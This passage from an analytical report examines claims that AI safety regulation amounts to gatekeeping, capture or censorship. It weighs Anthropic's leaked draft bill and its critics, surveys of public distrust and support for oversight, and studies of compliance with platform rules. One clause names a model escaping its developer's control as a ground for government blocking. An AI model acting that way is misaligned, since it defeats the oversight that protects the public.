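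If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model at the compute line would cost roughly $14 million, and training a leading one about $1.4 billion. Many start-ups can raise $14 million, and more will cross the line as computing gets cheaper. That hardly matters if the bill's duties apply only to developers that also meet the revenue test. But if crossing the compute line is enough, Sacks is right that the bill would eventually cover developers far behind the frontier.

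Congress could solve this by setting the threshold relative to the largest models at any given time. Sacks might accept that, since he wrote in October that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On this point the two sides disagree about where to set the threshold, a much smaller dispute than the word "capture" suggests.

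### A cartel, or a head start for followers

In September, Sacks also accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they make or sell, and a joint slowdown might count as such an agreement. Amodei seems to have seen the problem, because he wrote that it would help if the government mediated the discussions, for antitrust reasons.

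Who would benefit from a slowdown depends on whom it covers. Erickson says Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and the gap will close unless Washington preserves it. If Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days applied only to the leading companies, Meta could catch up sooner. If it applied to everyone near the frontier, the leaders could more easily stay ahead. A slowdown that covers only the leaders is hard to call a cartel, but it would do little about a dangerous model from a company just behind them.

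### The opposite complaint about Anthropic's bill

Advocates of stronger regulation also called Anthropic's draft AI safety bill self-serving, but they thought it was too weak. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

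Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The draft required the court to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, but didn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. The draft also let the evaluators who check AI companies certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audits.

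Bullock's prediction undermines Sacks's. If audits are cheap and lenient, they can't also be a fixed cost that start-ups can't afford. The draft might still burden small firms through its security requirements, for example, which Hashim considers an improvement on the main rival bill in Congress. But the provisions that angered safety advocates would shield every developer, large or small, from the government. They look more like a company's attempt to protect itself from regulators than an attempt to use regulators against its competitors.

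Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill put ideas the company had already published into legislative language and didn't include everything the company wanted passed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Cimino had missed the central objection to the bill. Cimino did promise to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

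Amodei's November essay went further than the draft. He wrote that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states may exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these passages with approval. The November essay answers Erickson's complaint that the September one ignored product liability, which grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic more than a start-up. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to invite strict state laws and lawsuits as well, but an essay isn't binding, and a revised bill would be better evidence of what Anthropic wants.

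### Closed models and concentrated power

Critics can worry that safety rules give a few companies too much power, even if those companies never profit from the rules. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but argues that fear of these dangers is leading towards a "permissioned frontier", where the best scientists can do leading research only if they join one of a few secretive companies. Universities made many of the discoveries behind modern AI but can barely use the best systems built on them.

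Konwinski's main historical comparison is the internet. Telephone and computer companies could have made it a closed network, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed systems that anyone could build on without permission. Konwinski also argues that openness makes technology safer, because medicine and aviation improved when outsiders could find mistakes and challenge assumptions.

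The comparison has limits. Open protocols didn't stop a few companies from dominating internet search, advertising and online shopping. An amateur also can't learn how to make a pathogen from a communication protocol. Konwinski wants a research commons rather than openness regardless of the risks. Scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power, leading models, and public and charitable money. He concedes it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes having less money would push researchers towards ideas the companies overlook.

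The proposed commons could let researchers study a dangerous model without giving everyone a copy, so it avoids the usual objection to publishing weights. Somebody would still have to decide who gets access. Universities and public funders might decide more fairly than a company that competes with the applicants, but elite capture could still occur if a famous university crowded out a small one.

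Power may also become more concentrated for reasons that have little to do with ambition. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If those employees are right, the companies may keep their best models to themselves for good reasons and still end up with abilities that nobody else has. Konwinski's concern would apply even if the companies were sincere about safety, because they would hold the same power.

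### Safety experts as censors

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the censorship claim in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, urging readers not to let "the thought police" suppress AI. Pointing to social media, he argued that once a company has a system for blocking terrible content, officials and activists will press it to block more and more speech they dislike. In a milder version, Konwinski objects that a handful of companies decide which paths of research are permissible.

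Andreessen's worry about widening rules is reasonable, given how broad Fable 5's first biology filter was. But instructions for growing a pathogen aren't a political opinion, and a filter can block them whatever the user believes. The claim is stronger when a model refuses to discuss a contested view, or when a company won't reveal which subjects it restricts. Categories published in enough detail, such as the list behind Anthropic's biology filter if it were detailed enough, would let outsiders see whether the rules had spread from dangerous methods to unpopular ideas.

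Some opponents of censorship have made content rules of their own. In July 2025, while Sacks was the president's AI adviser, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order requiring agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Officials have to judge what counts as neutral, so the order moves some power over AI's answers from companies to the government.

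Critics also disagree about how much power the experts have. Erickson expects any new federal agency to draw its advisers from charities that Anthropic's investors fund, and to use METR, a research group that tests AI models, as its outside evaluator. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. If Gyges is right, METR is currently too weak to censor anyone. It could gain that power if a law made its approval compulsory, and its ties to the industry would then matter much more.

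### Decisions without the public

Karpf studies political communication and is much friendlier to regulation than Sacks. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that an industry shouldn't design its own oversight. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise thinks that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. These writers use the word "capture", as Sacks does, but they want a stronger state as the remedy.

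Karpf's main example is the outside evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Pay is also a problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of that will probably end up applying to the company. If Anthropic's funders match the salary, the evaluator depends on them. A public agency could end that dependence by paying evaluators from a levy on all frontier companies, but evaluators would probably still be tempted to apply to Anthropic.

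VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as saying in November that only a legal mandate can ensure that every company complies. That answers part of Karpf's argument, since Amodei is not relying on voluntary promises. But Anthropic had shown its draft to a small number of congressional offices, and the public saw it only because of a leak. Legislators need technical information that the companies have, but they could hear it in public, alongside evidence from critics and competitors, and then write the law themselves.

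Elected legislators have had a say in frontier AI policy, along with executives and federal officials. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and two members of Congress from different parties, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would have overridden all three state laws, and that the FRONTIER Act would do much the same. Anthropic's draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. The draft would have taken decisions away from legislatures that had already made them, which is better evidence for this claim than anything in Amodei's essays.

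### Rich countries and everyone else

At the Delhi summit in February, the Indian prime minister and the head of the United Nations made the mildest version of the claim that safety serves the powerful when they called for AI to belong to everyone. The pacing proposals give the complaint a more concrete basis. Amodei wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards, and the leading ones are nearly all American. India is a democracy, but without a frontier company it would have little part in that agreement. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks coordination with China. Under such arrangements, a country that has never been a threat to anyone can lose access to models or chips.

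The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 provoked a similar complaint. It recognised five nuclear powers and called on all other countries to give up such weapons. India considered this discriminatory and never signed. Nearly every other country joined. In return, the treaty promised them help with peaceful nuclear energy and committed the five to pursue disarmament. Many members think the five have neglected that commitment, and this has damaged the treaty's standing.

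Defenders of international limits can reply that an engineered virus wouldn't stop at a border, so people in poorer countries benefit from a restriction even if a foreign government imposes it. But that doesn't justify excluding them from setting it. In November, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Such a pact could partly answer the complaint if countries without AI companies helped write it and got affordable access to AI's benefits in return.

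### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay, according to Reuters figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Investors apparently didn't expect Amodei's proposals to hurt the company, although one morning's trading can't show why. Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough about AI to delay selling shares to the public. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, goes further and calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. But frightening warnings can also lose a company customers and political support. Erickson cites a report that Anthropic would list a backlash against AI as a risk to its investors.

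The critics have interests too. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups that would gain if regulators left them alone. He also advises an administration that has been fighting Anthropic in court. Andreessen's firm has invested in many AI companies. Konwinski co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, which benefit from wide access to good models, and he leads an institute that funds the kind of open research he recommends. Countries without frontier companies want cheaper access to models and a chance to build their own industry.

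Erickson argues that safety advocates aren't independent either, because Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have both invested in Anthropic and given large sums to AI safety groups. Both men did so, but Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, not Moskovitz as Erickson says. The donors may be funding sincere advocates of rules that would profit them. Or they may have feared AI first, and then funded both the campaign and the company they thought most careful. The advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they work on its behalf.

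### What posts and columns can't show

Nobody appears to have published a systematic content analysis of how people online discuss AI safety as gatekeeping or censorship. Without one, there are no reliable counts of how often people make claims such as the five above, or whether the charge has become more common. Researchers could get these counts by sampling posts from a defined period and set of platforms, then sorting them by claim under written rules. At least two people would apply the rules separately and report how often they agreed.

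Some figures from the pacing dispute aren't evidence of public opinion, though they look like it. In The Alpena News, Erickson reports that a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, drew 165 million views. A view may come from someone who agreed, disagreed or scrolled past. Erickson adds that Parker Thayer sampled 3,500 accounts that had reposted it and found that 76% were foreign. Most users of X, where Coxon posted, live outside the United States, so the 76% means little without a comparable figure for ordinary posts. It also doesn't show what the people who reposted it thought about Anthropic or regulation.

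Sacks's October post about the compute line had 133 likes when 24/7 Wall St. featured it, and the site took this as a sign of active debate among people who follow technology policy. We can't tell from 133 likes what even that small group thinks, though the post may well have influenced people in Washington.

Posts and columns are good evidence that an argument exists, and they let readers judge its quality. They can't show how many people agree with it, because people with strong views post more often, platforms promote posts that provoke a reaction, and editors tend to pick writers who take a clear side. Someone who shares a post about "regulatory capture" may also want fewer rules, as Sacks does, or stricter ones, as Karpf does. To find out how common each view is, researchers would have to ask a representative sample of people about each claim separately.

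## What surveys show about distrust and support for oversight

In June 2026 the American polling company Verasight asked 1,690 US adults why AI companies propose rules for their own industry. 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Yet 89% of the sample supported making companies publish the results of their safety tests, and about 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. Many Americans clearly doubt the companies' motives and still want oversight, but it is less clear whether those doubts are a reason for their support.

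### The questions Verasight asked

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) came close to asking about the charge of regulatory capture when it asked about AI companies' motives for proposing regulations for the industry. The question didn't name a company or a rule. The most popular answer was that the proposals were mainly meant to help the companies themselves, by producing rules that "favor established players and block competition". The opposite answer was that they were "primarily designed to protect the public" and that the companies were "genuinely trying to prevent harm from AI". People could also say that both motives counted equally, or that they weren't sure.

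| Question | Answers | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Why AI companies propose rules | To benefit the companies 43%, to protect the public 9%, both equally 15% | 33% |
| Whom people trust more to judge whether a disputed model is safe | US government 30%, Anthropic 14% | 56% |
| Who should have the final say in safety disputes | Government 49%, AI companies 15% | 35% |
| Making companies publish safety tests of their most powerful systems | Support 89%, oppose 11% | Not offered |
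| Making independent evaluators review those systems before release | Support 89%, oppose 11% | Not offered |
| Letting the federal government block a system "if it is found to pose a risk" | Support 81%, oppose 19% | Not offered |

When Verasight let people say they weren't sure, at least a third did. The three questions about regulation offered neither that option nor a neutral one, so people who had never thought about safety tests had to pick a side. The 89% therefore probably includes many guesses. But 55% strongly supported disclosure, so indifference can't explain most of the result.

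Verasight's questionnaire and its summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), date the interviews to 18–19 June, while its press article, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), dates them to 18–29 June. The shorter period is almost certainly right, since the article came out on 29 June. The summary puts support for the blocking power at 80% instead of 81%, apparently because of rounding.

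Verasight paid for the survey itself. It sells polling to academics, news organisations and large companies, so it gains from results that attract attention. But it has no obvious stake in whether governments regulate AI.

Verasight hasn't published how many of the people who suspected the companies also supported oversight, but a minimum can be calculated from the totals. About 43% of adults were suspicious and 11% opposed disclosure. Even if every opponent was suspicious, at least 32% of adults were suspicious and supported disclosure, which is about three-quarters of the suspicious group. By the same reasoning, more than half of the suspicious group would let the government block a risky system.

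The totals don't show whether people who are suspicious of the companies are more or less likely than others to support disclosure. If all the opponents of disclosure were suspicious of the companies, support would be 75% among the suspicious and 100% among everyone else. If none of them were, support would be 100% among the suspicious and 81% among everyone else. The true figures are presumably somewhere in between.

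### Support when people have an alternative

Almost anyone will support a safety rule if the question mentions no drawback or alternative. Pollsters can correct for this by making people choose between two policies, as in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute is a think tank that favours binding rules on AI, so it has an interest in finding that voters agree. On 10–11 June it surveyed 1,007 likely voters recruited from online panels that anyone can join.

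Voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. That last result is the least informative, because the mandatory standards were described as stopping people from using AI to make biological weapons, while the alternative put all the responsibility on users who broke the law.

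Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight question wordings. A poll's sponsor can therefore shift the result by almost 20 percentage points by choosing the wording, though a majority supported oversight under all eight. The alternative offered to respondents mattered just as much. When they chose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban, but only 38% did when the alternative was allowing them with AI guardrails.

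Pollsters with less at stake have also found majorities for more regulation. YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025) let people answer "no change" or "not sure", and 71% wanted more regulation of AI, including 50% who wanted much more. Another 7% wanted less, and 14% weren't sure. YouGov is a commercial pollster and asked the same question about dozens of industries, so respondents had little reason to think it wanted a particular answer about AI.

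The most careful American evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Annenberg is a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania with no product or bill to promote, and it uses a panel based on random selection instead of volunteers. In February and March, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% said so in June and July, a rise small enough to be chance. Only 8% in each survey said it had done too much. In the summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said it had done too little.

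Fox News leans conservative and profits from striking headlines, but it hires a Democratic and a Republican firm to run its polls together. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in its May poll, 80% of registered voters said AI regulation should put protecting the public interest before promoting innovation. Few people will say they oppose the public interest, so the size of that majority means little. A more interesting result is that 54% wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, slightly more than the 51% who said this of the federal government. Some may have meant that companies should write the rules, and others that companies should fix the problems they cause.

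### Distrust of companies and of everyone else

People who want oversight of the companies don't necessarily trust anyone to provide it. In July, YouGov interviewed 1,275 adults for the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group of about 200 technology companies that wants to limit the power of the largest ones. According to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*, 71% agreed that Big Tech was too powerful, and 68% supported using existing antitrust law against it. The association had an interest in these results because its members would benefit from such action.

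The same poll found that fewer than one in five people trusted Big Tech to manage AI. Nearly half trusted none of the institutions listed, which included Congress, the Trump administration, state and local officials, and small businesses. This finding is more credible than the others because distrust of small businesses doesn't help the sponsor's case.

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in June 2026, 52% of registered voters called Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% said the reverse. In 2019, 35% had named the tech companies and 58% the government. Respondents had to pick one, so the results don't show how many fear both.

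Even people who favour regulation are often unsure who should be in charge. In Annenberg's survey early in the year, 52% said the federal government should take the lead, 15% said the states and 33% didn't know. In Verasight's survey, just under half of respondents wanted the government to be the final judge of safety disputes, three times as many as chose the companies. Democrats and Republicans favoured the government almost equally.

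### Two hypotheses

Distrust of AI companies could raise or lower people's support for oversight. Similarly, a diner who suspects that a restaurant's kitchen is dirty may want a health inspector to visit. But a diner who thinks restaurant owners bribe inspectors, or get them to close down rival restaurants, may see no point in inspections.

According to the demand hypothesis, people who distrust AI companies want someone else to oversee them. The cynicism hypothesis is that distrustful people come to think the companies will control any overseer, and lose faith in oversight generally.

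| Situation | Demand hypothesis | Cynicism hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A person distrusts only the companies | Wants more outside oversight than average | Wants less than average |
| A person distrusts the government too | Still wants rules, perhaps with independent evaluators | Expects capture and gives up on rules |
| Companies write a rule | Prefers a government version | Likes neither version |
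| Companies endorse a rule that others wrote | Suspects it is weak and wants a stricter one | Suspects it blocks rivals and opposes all such rules |

Verasight's totals rule out an extreme version of the cynicism hypothesis, in which most people who suspect the companies reject oversight, but not a milder one, in which suspicion reduces support that would otherwise be almost universal. The Little Tech poll also fits the demand hypothesis better. Nearly half of respondents trusted no institution to manage AI and 68% supported antitrust action, so some must want officials they don't trust to act against companies they trust even less.

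Verasight's results by age seem to point to cynicism. Adults under 30 were the most suspicious, with 53% saying the proposals mainly benefited the companies, compared with 39% of those aged 65 and over. They were also the most likely to oppose mandatory disclosure, at 17% compared with 4% of the oldest group. Young adults are wary of business in general. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), 79% of those under 30 didn't trust businesses to use AI responsibly, more than in any other age group.

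But young people are also less afraid of AI, which may explain their lower support for oversight. In Verasight's survey, 34% of those under 30 were very concerned about AI helping to make biological or chemical weapons, compared with 59% of the oldest group. The youngest group was also the most likely, at 58%, to give the government the final say over safety, which doesn't fit the idea that they are cynical. Researchers need to compare individuals rather than age groups to separate the effects of fear and distrust.

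### What trust and fear predict

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults to measure trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems, and how dangerous people thought AI was. It then estimated how well each of these predicted support for slowing AI down and for banning some advanced kinds, such as AI smarter than humans.

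The results are standardised coefficients, which put all the measures on the same scale. A coefficient of 0.20 means that a person who scores one standard deviation higher on the predictor than an otherwise similar person is on average 0.20 standard deviations more supportive. The table gives each coefficient before and after the researchers adjusted for perceived risk.

| Predictor | Slowing AI, before | Slowing AI, after | Bans, before | Bans, after |
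|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

Distrust of AI companies goes with more support for regulation to slow AI, as the demand hypothesis predicts, as long as people don't also distrust the government. A person who trusts AI companies one standard deviation less than an otherwise similar person supports slowing AI by 0.14 more. If the same person also trusts the government one standard deviation less, support falls by 0.16, which roughly cancels out the increase.

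People who distrust the companies also tend to distrust the government. The survey's direct question about trust in governments had a correlation of 0.68 with its three-question measure of trust in AI companies. People who trusted the government were less likely than others to support slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), because they tended to trust the companies and the technology too. Trust in government was associated with more support for slowing AI only when the researchers compared people with similar trust in companies and AI.

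Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for bans. Once the researchers accounted for it, trust in companies no longer predicted support. People who distrust the companies may support bans because they think the companies are building something dangerous. But fear of AI may instead lead people to distrust the companies that build it, and a single survey can't show whether the distrust or the fear came first.

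Another reason for caution is that two of the three questions behind the measure of trust in government asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is different from trusting them to do it well. Using only the direct question about trust lowered the coefficient for slowing AI from 0.16 to 0.08. Slowing or banning AI is also more drastic than publishing a safety test, and a person could easily oppose a slowdown or ban but support publishing test results.

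A larger survey found no clear link between trust and support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries whether AI requires regulation. People who saw AI as a risk agreed more strongly, but trust in technology firms and trust in the government made no significant difference. The researchers asked about regulation in general, which even trusting people may favour, not about slowing or banning AI. In both studies, fear of AI mattered more than distrust of the companies.

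### When companies write the rules

An experiment can show whether people react to who writes a rule, because researchers can change the writer and keep everything else the same. Lundgren and Tallberg ran one in their December 2025 survey. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and picked one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally.

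People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. They were only about 3 points more likely to choose one if it was written by the government rather than by technology firms. The researchers found that these effects roughly add up, so people would choose a safety rule written by technology firms about 9 points more often than an innovation rule written by the government. People also rated technology firms' proposals above the midpoint of the scale on average.

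This experiment comes close to testing the charge of gatekeeping. If people thought companies used safety as a pretext, a safety aim should have counted for much less when companies wrote the rule. It counted for only about 1 point less, which could be chance. In a more detailed version of the analysis, the difference was about 2 points, which was probably real but still small.

Respondents may not have thought about the companies' motives, since the proposals didn't mention profits or competitors. About 39% failed an attention check, though excluding them hardly changed the results. People with high incomes, a lot of education and professional or managerial jobs cared more about who wrote the rules. Their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger than that of people with none of these advantages, and their preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker. Worry about who writes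 the rules may therefore be more common among people who write about AI policy than among the public.

Reactions also differed by country. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authorship, people in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. The authors suggest that people look to companies when they doubt that the state can manage a complicated technology. If so, the demand hypothesis applies only where the public is suspicious but still considers the government competent.

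Other international surveys also suggest that American results may not hold elsewhere. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asian countries are the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Distrust of human institutions may even make AI more attractive, a possibility Flanders and Nungsari discuss in *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. For example, someone who thinks local officials are corrupt might welcome a machine that seems less biased. The survey question was whether AI is good or bad for humanity, not whether governments should regulate it, so the results can't show how often distrust has this effect.

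### When a rule seems to favour large firms

A sharper test is to tell people that a rule helps large companies. Menon, Nissen and Osgood (2025) did this for climate policy in *Climate regulation's effects on businesses and public support for climate action*, a survey experiment with 2,000 Americans. One group read that new limits on greenhouse gases would be especially costly for small and medium-sized companies, some of which might close, and would hurt large companies less. Another group read that the limits would mainly hurt heavy polluters. A third group read neither.

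On a seven-point scale, people who read that large companies would be treated leniently supported the regulations about half a point less than people who read about heavy polluters, and clearly less than people who read nothing. The drop was 0.57 points among people with a negative view of big corporations and 0.31 among those with a more positive view. The difference between these two drops could be due to chance, though it was larger and statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds and politics.

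The result counts against a simple version of the demand hypothesis. Americans who dislike big business became less willing to support the rule and didn't ask for tougher treatment of big business, at least on the question the researchers asked. If AI safety rules work the same way, Sacks's argument that regulation crushes start-ups could reduce public support for those rules, and exempting small firms, as New York does, might restore some of it.

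The two cases differ, though. The text warned that small businesses might close, so people may have reacted to that rather than to the advantage for large firms. Readers of that text also worried more about jobs like their own. Most people don't work for a company that trains frontier models, so a similar argument about AI might affect them less. The experiment also didn't offer the option of a stricter rule for large companies, which supporters of the demand hypothesis would expect people to choose.

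These experiments suggest that people can distrust companies and want oversight in general, as the demand hypothesis holds, but may turn against a particular rule when they learn that it favours those companies, as the cynicism hypothesis holds.

### Opinions that may not last

People can answer a question about AI regulation without having a settled opinion. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and compared their answers to four questions. The correlations between first and second answers ranged from 0.55 to 0.66. The highest was for a question about behaviour, how often people had used AI in the past month, so some of the change probably reflects changes in people's lives or careless answers. Annenberg didn't publish a correlation for its question on regulation. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over the same period, so views on AI can change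 quickly once an issue becomes concrete.

Support may also be broad but shallow, with fewer people picking a sensible proposal from a list of things to ask for than agreeing with it when a pollster reads it out. For *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), Verasight asked people earlier in June to tick every AI policy they would ask their state or federal policymakers to adopt. Only 39.9% picked the most popular policy, a tax on AI that would pay a dividend, though just 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

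The political parties could change these opinions too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The government hasn’t done enough to regulate AI, most Americans say* reports that Annenberg's researchers found Democrats and Republicans closer on AI than on several other issues. Political scientist Matt Levendusky told the paper that either party could gain by convincing voters it had the right approach. Once voters associate oversight with one party, supporters of the other may turn against it.

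Verasight's June survey included a small experiment on whether naming a bill's sponsor changes support for it. The survey described a bill that would make AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund, and told a random half of respondents that the sponsor was the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Overall support was 69% without Sanders's name and 64% with it, a difference that could be partly due to chance. Among Republicans, support was 59% without the name and 48% with it. A proposal's backers can affect its support, but we can't infer from the effect of a politician's name how Anthropic's or OpenAI's name would affect it.

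### Limits on one's own use

The questions in these polls covered disclosure, testing and blocking a company's product, where the visible burden falls on someone other than the respondent. None covered whether people would accept the access restrictions that critics most often call gatekeeping. A person can want the government to stop a dangerous model and still be angry when a chatbot refuses to answer a question about a child's medicine.

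A better question would describe how the rule would inconvenience the respondent. For example, a pollster could ask whether people would show a passport before using a leading model, or accept that it would sometimes refuse harmless medical questions, if this made it harder for others to build a biological weapon. The pollster could then vary who imposes the rule and whether people can appeal. Many might accept the inconvenience, as they do at airports. But their answers would still be opinions, and some people who approve of a rule will try to get around it when it affects them.

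Questions about trust also don't measure perceived legitimacy. Verasight's question about the final say comes closest, because it is about who should decide rather than who has good motives. But it covers disputes between governments and companies, and leaves out users blocked by a company's filter.

### The missing experiment

Verasight could use data it already has to show whether support for oversight differs between people who suspect the companies and people who don't. It would need to compare people with similar levels of concern about AI, because otherwise the result might only show that people who worry more about AI want more regulation.

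To measure the effect of the suspicion itself, researchers would have to vary it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies whether AI companies endorse a safety rule and then measures public support for it. Researchers could describe the same rule, such as mandatory outside testing of frontier models, to everyone. They would tell one random group that the largest AI companies support the rule, another that they oppose it, and a third nothing about the companies. Everyone would then rate that rule, a stricter one, and no rule at all.

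If endorsement lowered support for the rule but raised support for the stricter one, distrust would be creating demand for tougher oversight. If it lowered support for both, the cynicism hypothesis would look right. Endorsement might also raise support, since people could reason that a rule must be sensible if even the companies it binds accept it. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 65%, the experiment would need about 1,400 people in each group, making it about two and a half times the size of Verasight's survey.

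## Whether people comply less with rules they think unfair

Complying with a rule means doing what it requires, for whatever reason. Someone may follow AI companies' rules even after telling a pollster that the companies can't be trusted, or may break a rule that gets in the way despite wanting strict rules. When a model refuses a security tester's request, the tester complies by dropping the request or applying for vetted access, and fails to comply by disguising the request or borrowing a colleague's approved account.

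### Conviction, fear and lack of an alternative

Tyler's theory contrasts obeying a rule because it seems legitimate with obeying from fear of punishment. Tracey Meares, a Yale law professor who works with Tyler, says people who obey only from fear haven't "internalized the value of obeying the law" (*Justice That We Can Trust with Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler*, a Reimagining the Internet podcast interview). People may also obey because they have nowhere else to go, which matters for AI.

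These reasons for complying are hard to tell apart until circumstances change. Suppose three testers each give up after a refusal. One accepts the company's right to refuse, one fears losing their account, and one knows of no other model that could do the job. If the company stops checking for evasion, the second tester may try again. If a rival releases an equally good model without the filter, the third will probably leave. Leaving breaks no rule, but it defeats the purpose of the filter if the rival model gives the dangerous answer.

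What counts as compliance also depends on who has to comply.

| Who must comply | What compliance involves | Why they might comply without conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Not evading filters or lying in an identity check | They could lose the account, or no other model is as good |
| Developers who build products on a model | Keeping to the terms of service | Their product stops working if the company cuts them off |
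| AI companies | Publishing safety reports, obeying government orders | Fines, lawsuits and lost contracts |
| States | Keeping treaty promises, respecting another country's export rules | Sanctions, or dependence on a supplier |

Nearly all the behavioural evidence is about users, and the best of it comes from social media, where companies also make rules that users never voted on.

### Removed posts on Facebook

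Tyler and Meares first tested their theory online with Matthew Katsaros and the social scientist Sudhir Venkatesh, in two studies of Facebook users whose posts the company had removed. *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide from the Social Media Governance Initiative (SMGI) at Yale Law School, summarises both studies. Katsaros directs SMGI and co-wrote the guide.

In the survey, people rated how fairly Facebook had treated them, and the researchers compared their answers with their rule-breaking before and afterwards. Among users with similar records, those who felt more fairly treated were less likely to break the rules again. This held for different kinds of violation, including nudity and harassment.

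In the second study, an experiment, a randomly chosen group of users received extra messages in the week after a removal. They then broke the rules less often than users who received none, an effect SMGI calls "small but significant". Because the group was chosen at random, either the messages caused the difference or it arose by chance.

It is less clear how the messages changed people's thinking. Tyler told the podcast that they emphasised the fairness of Facebook's procedures, but the guide describes them as teaching people the platform's rules. Someone who learns the rules may break fewer of them by accident without feeling more fairly treated. The group that got the messages also filed fewer appeals, perhaps because they accepted the removals more readily or perhaps because they decided that appealing was pointless.

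### The Twitter survey

Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, repeated the survey on a second platform. They invited users in mainly English-speaking countries who had broken Twitter's rules on hateful conduct, abuse or the promotion of suicide and self-harm within the previous 30 days. Twitter had required each of them to acknowledge the violation and delete the tweet before using the site again. Of the 186,405 people who saw the invitation, 10,487 started the survey and 6,385 finished it. Twitter supplied records of their violations for the six months before the survey and the 90 days after it.

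About a third of these people said they had thought the tweet was appropriate, 18.5% said they were defending themselves or someone else, and only 1.6% said they wanted to hurt someone. A quarter didn't know or weren't sure that Twitter had any rules about behaviour, although it had just enforced one against them.

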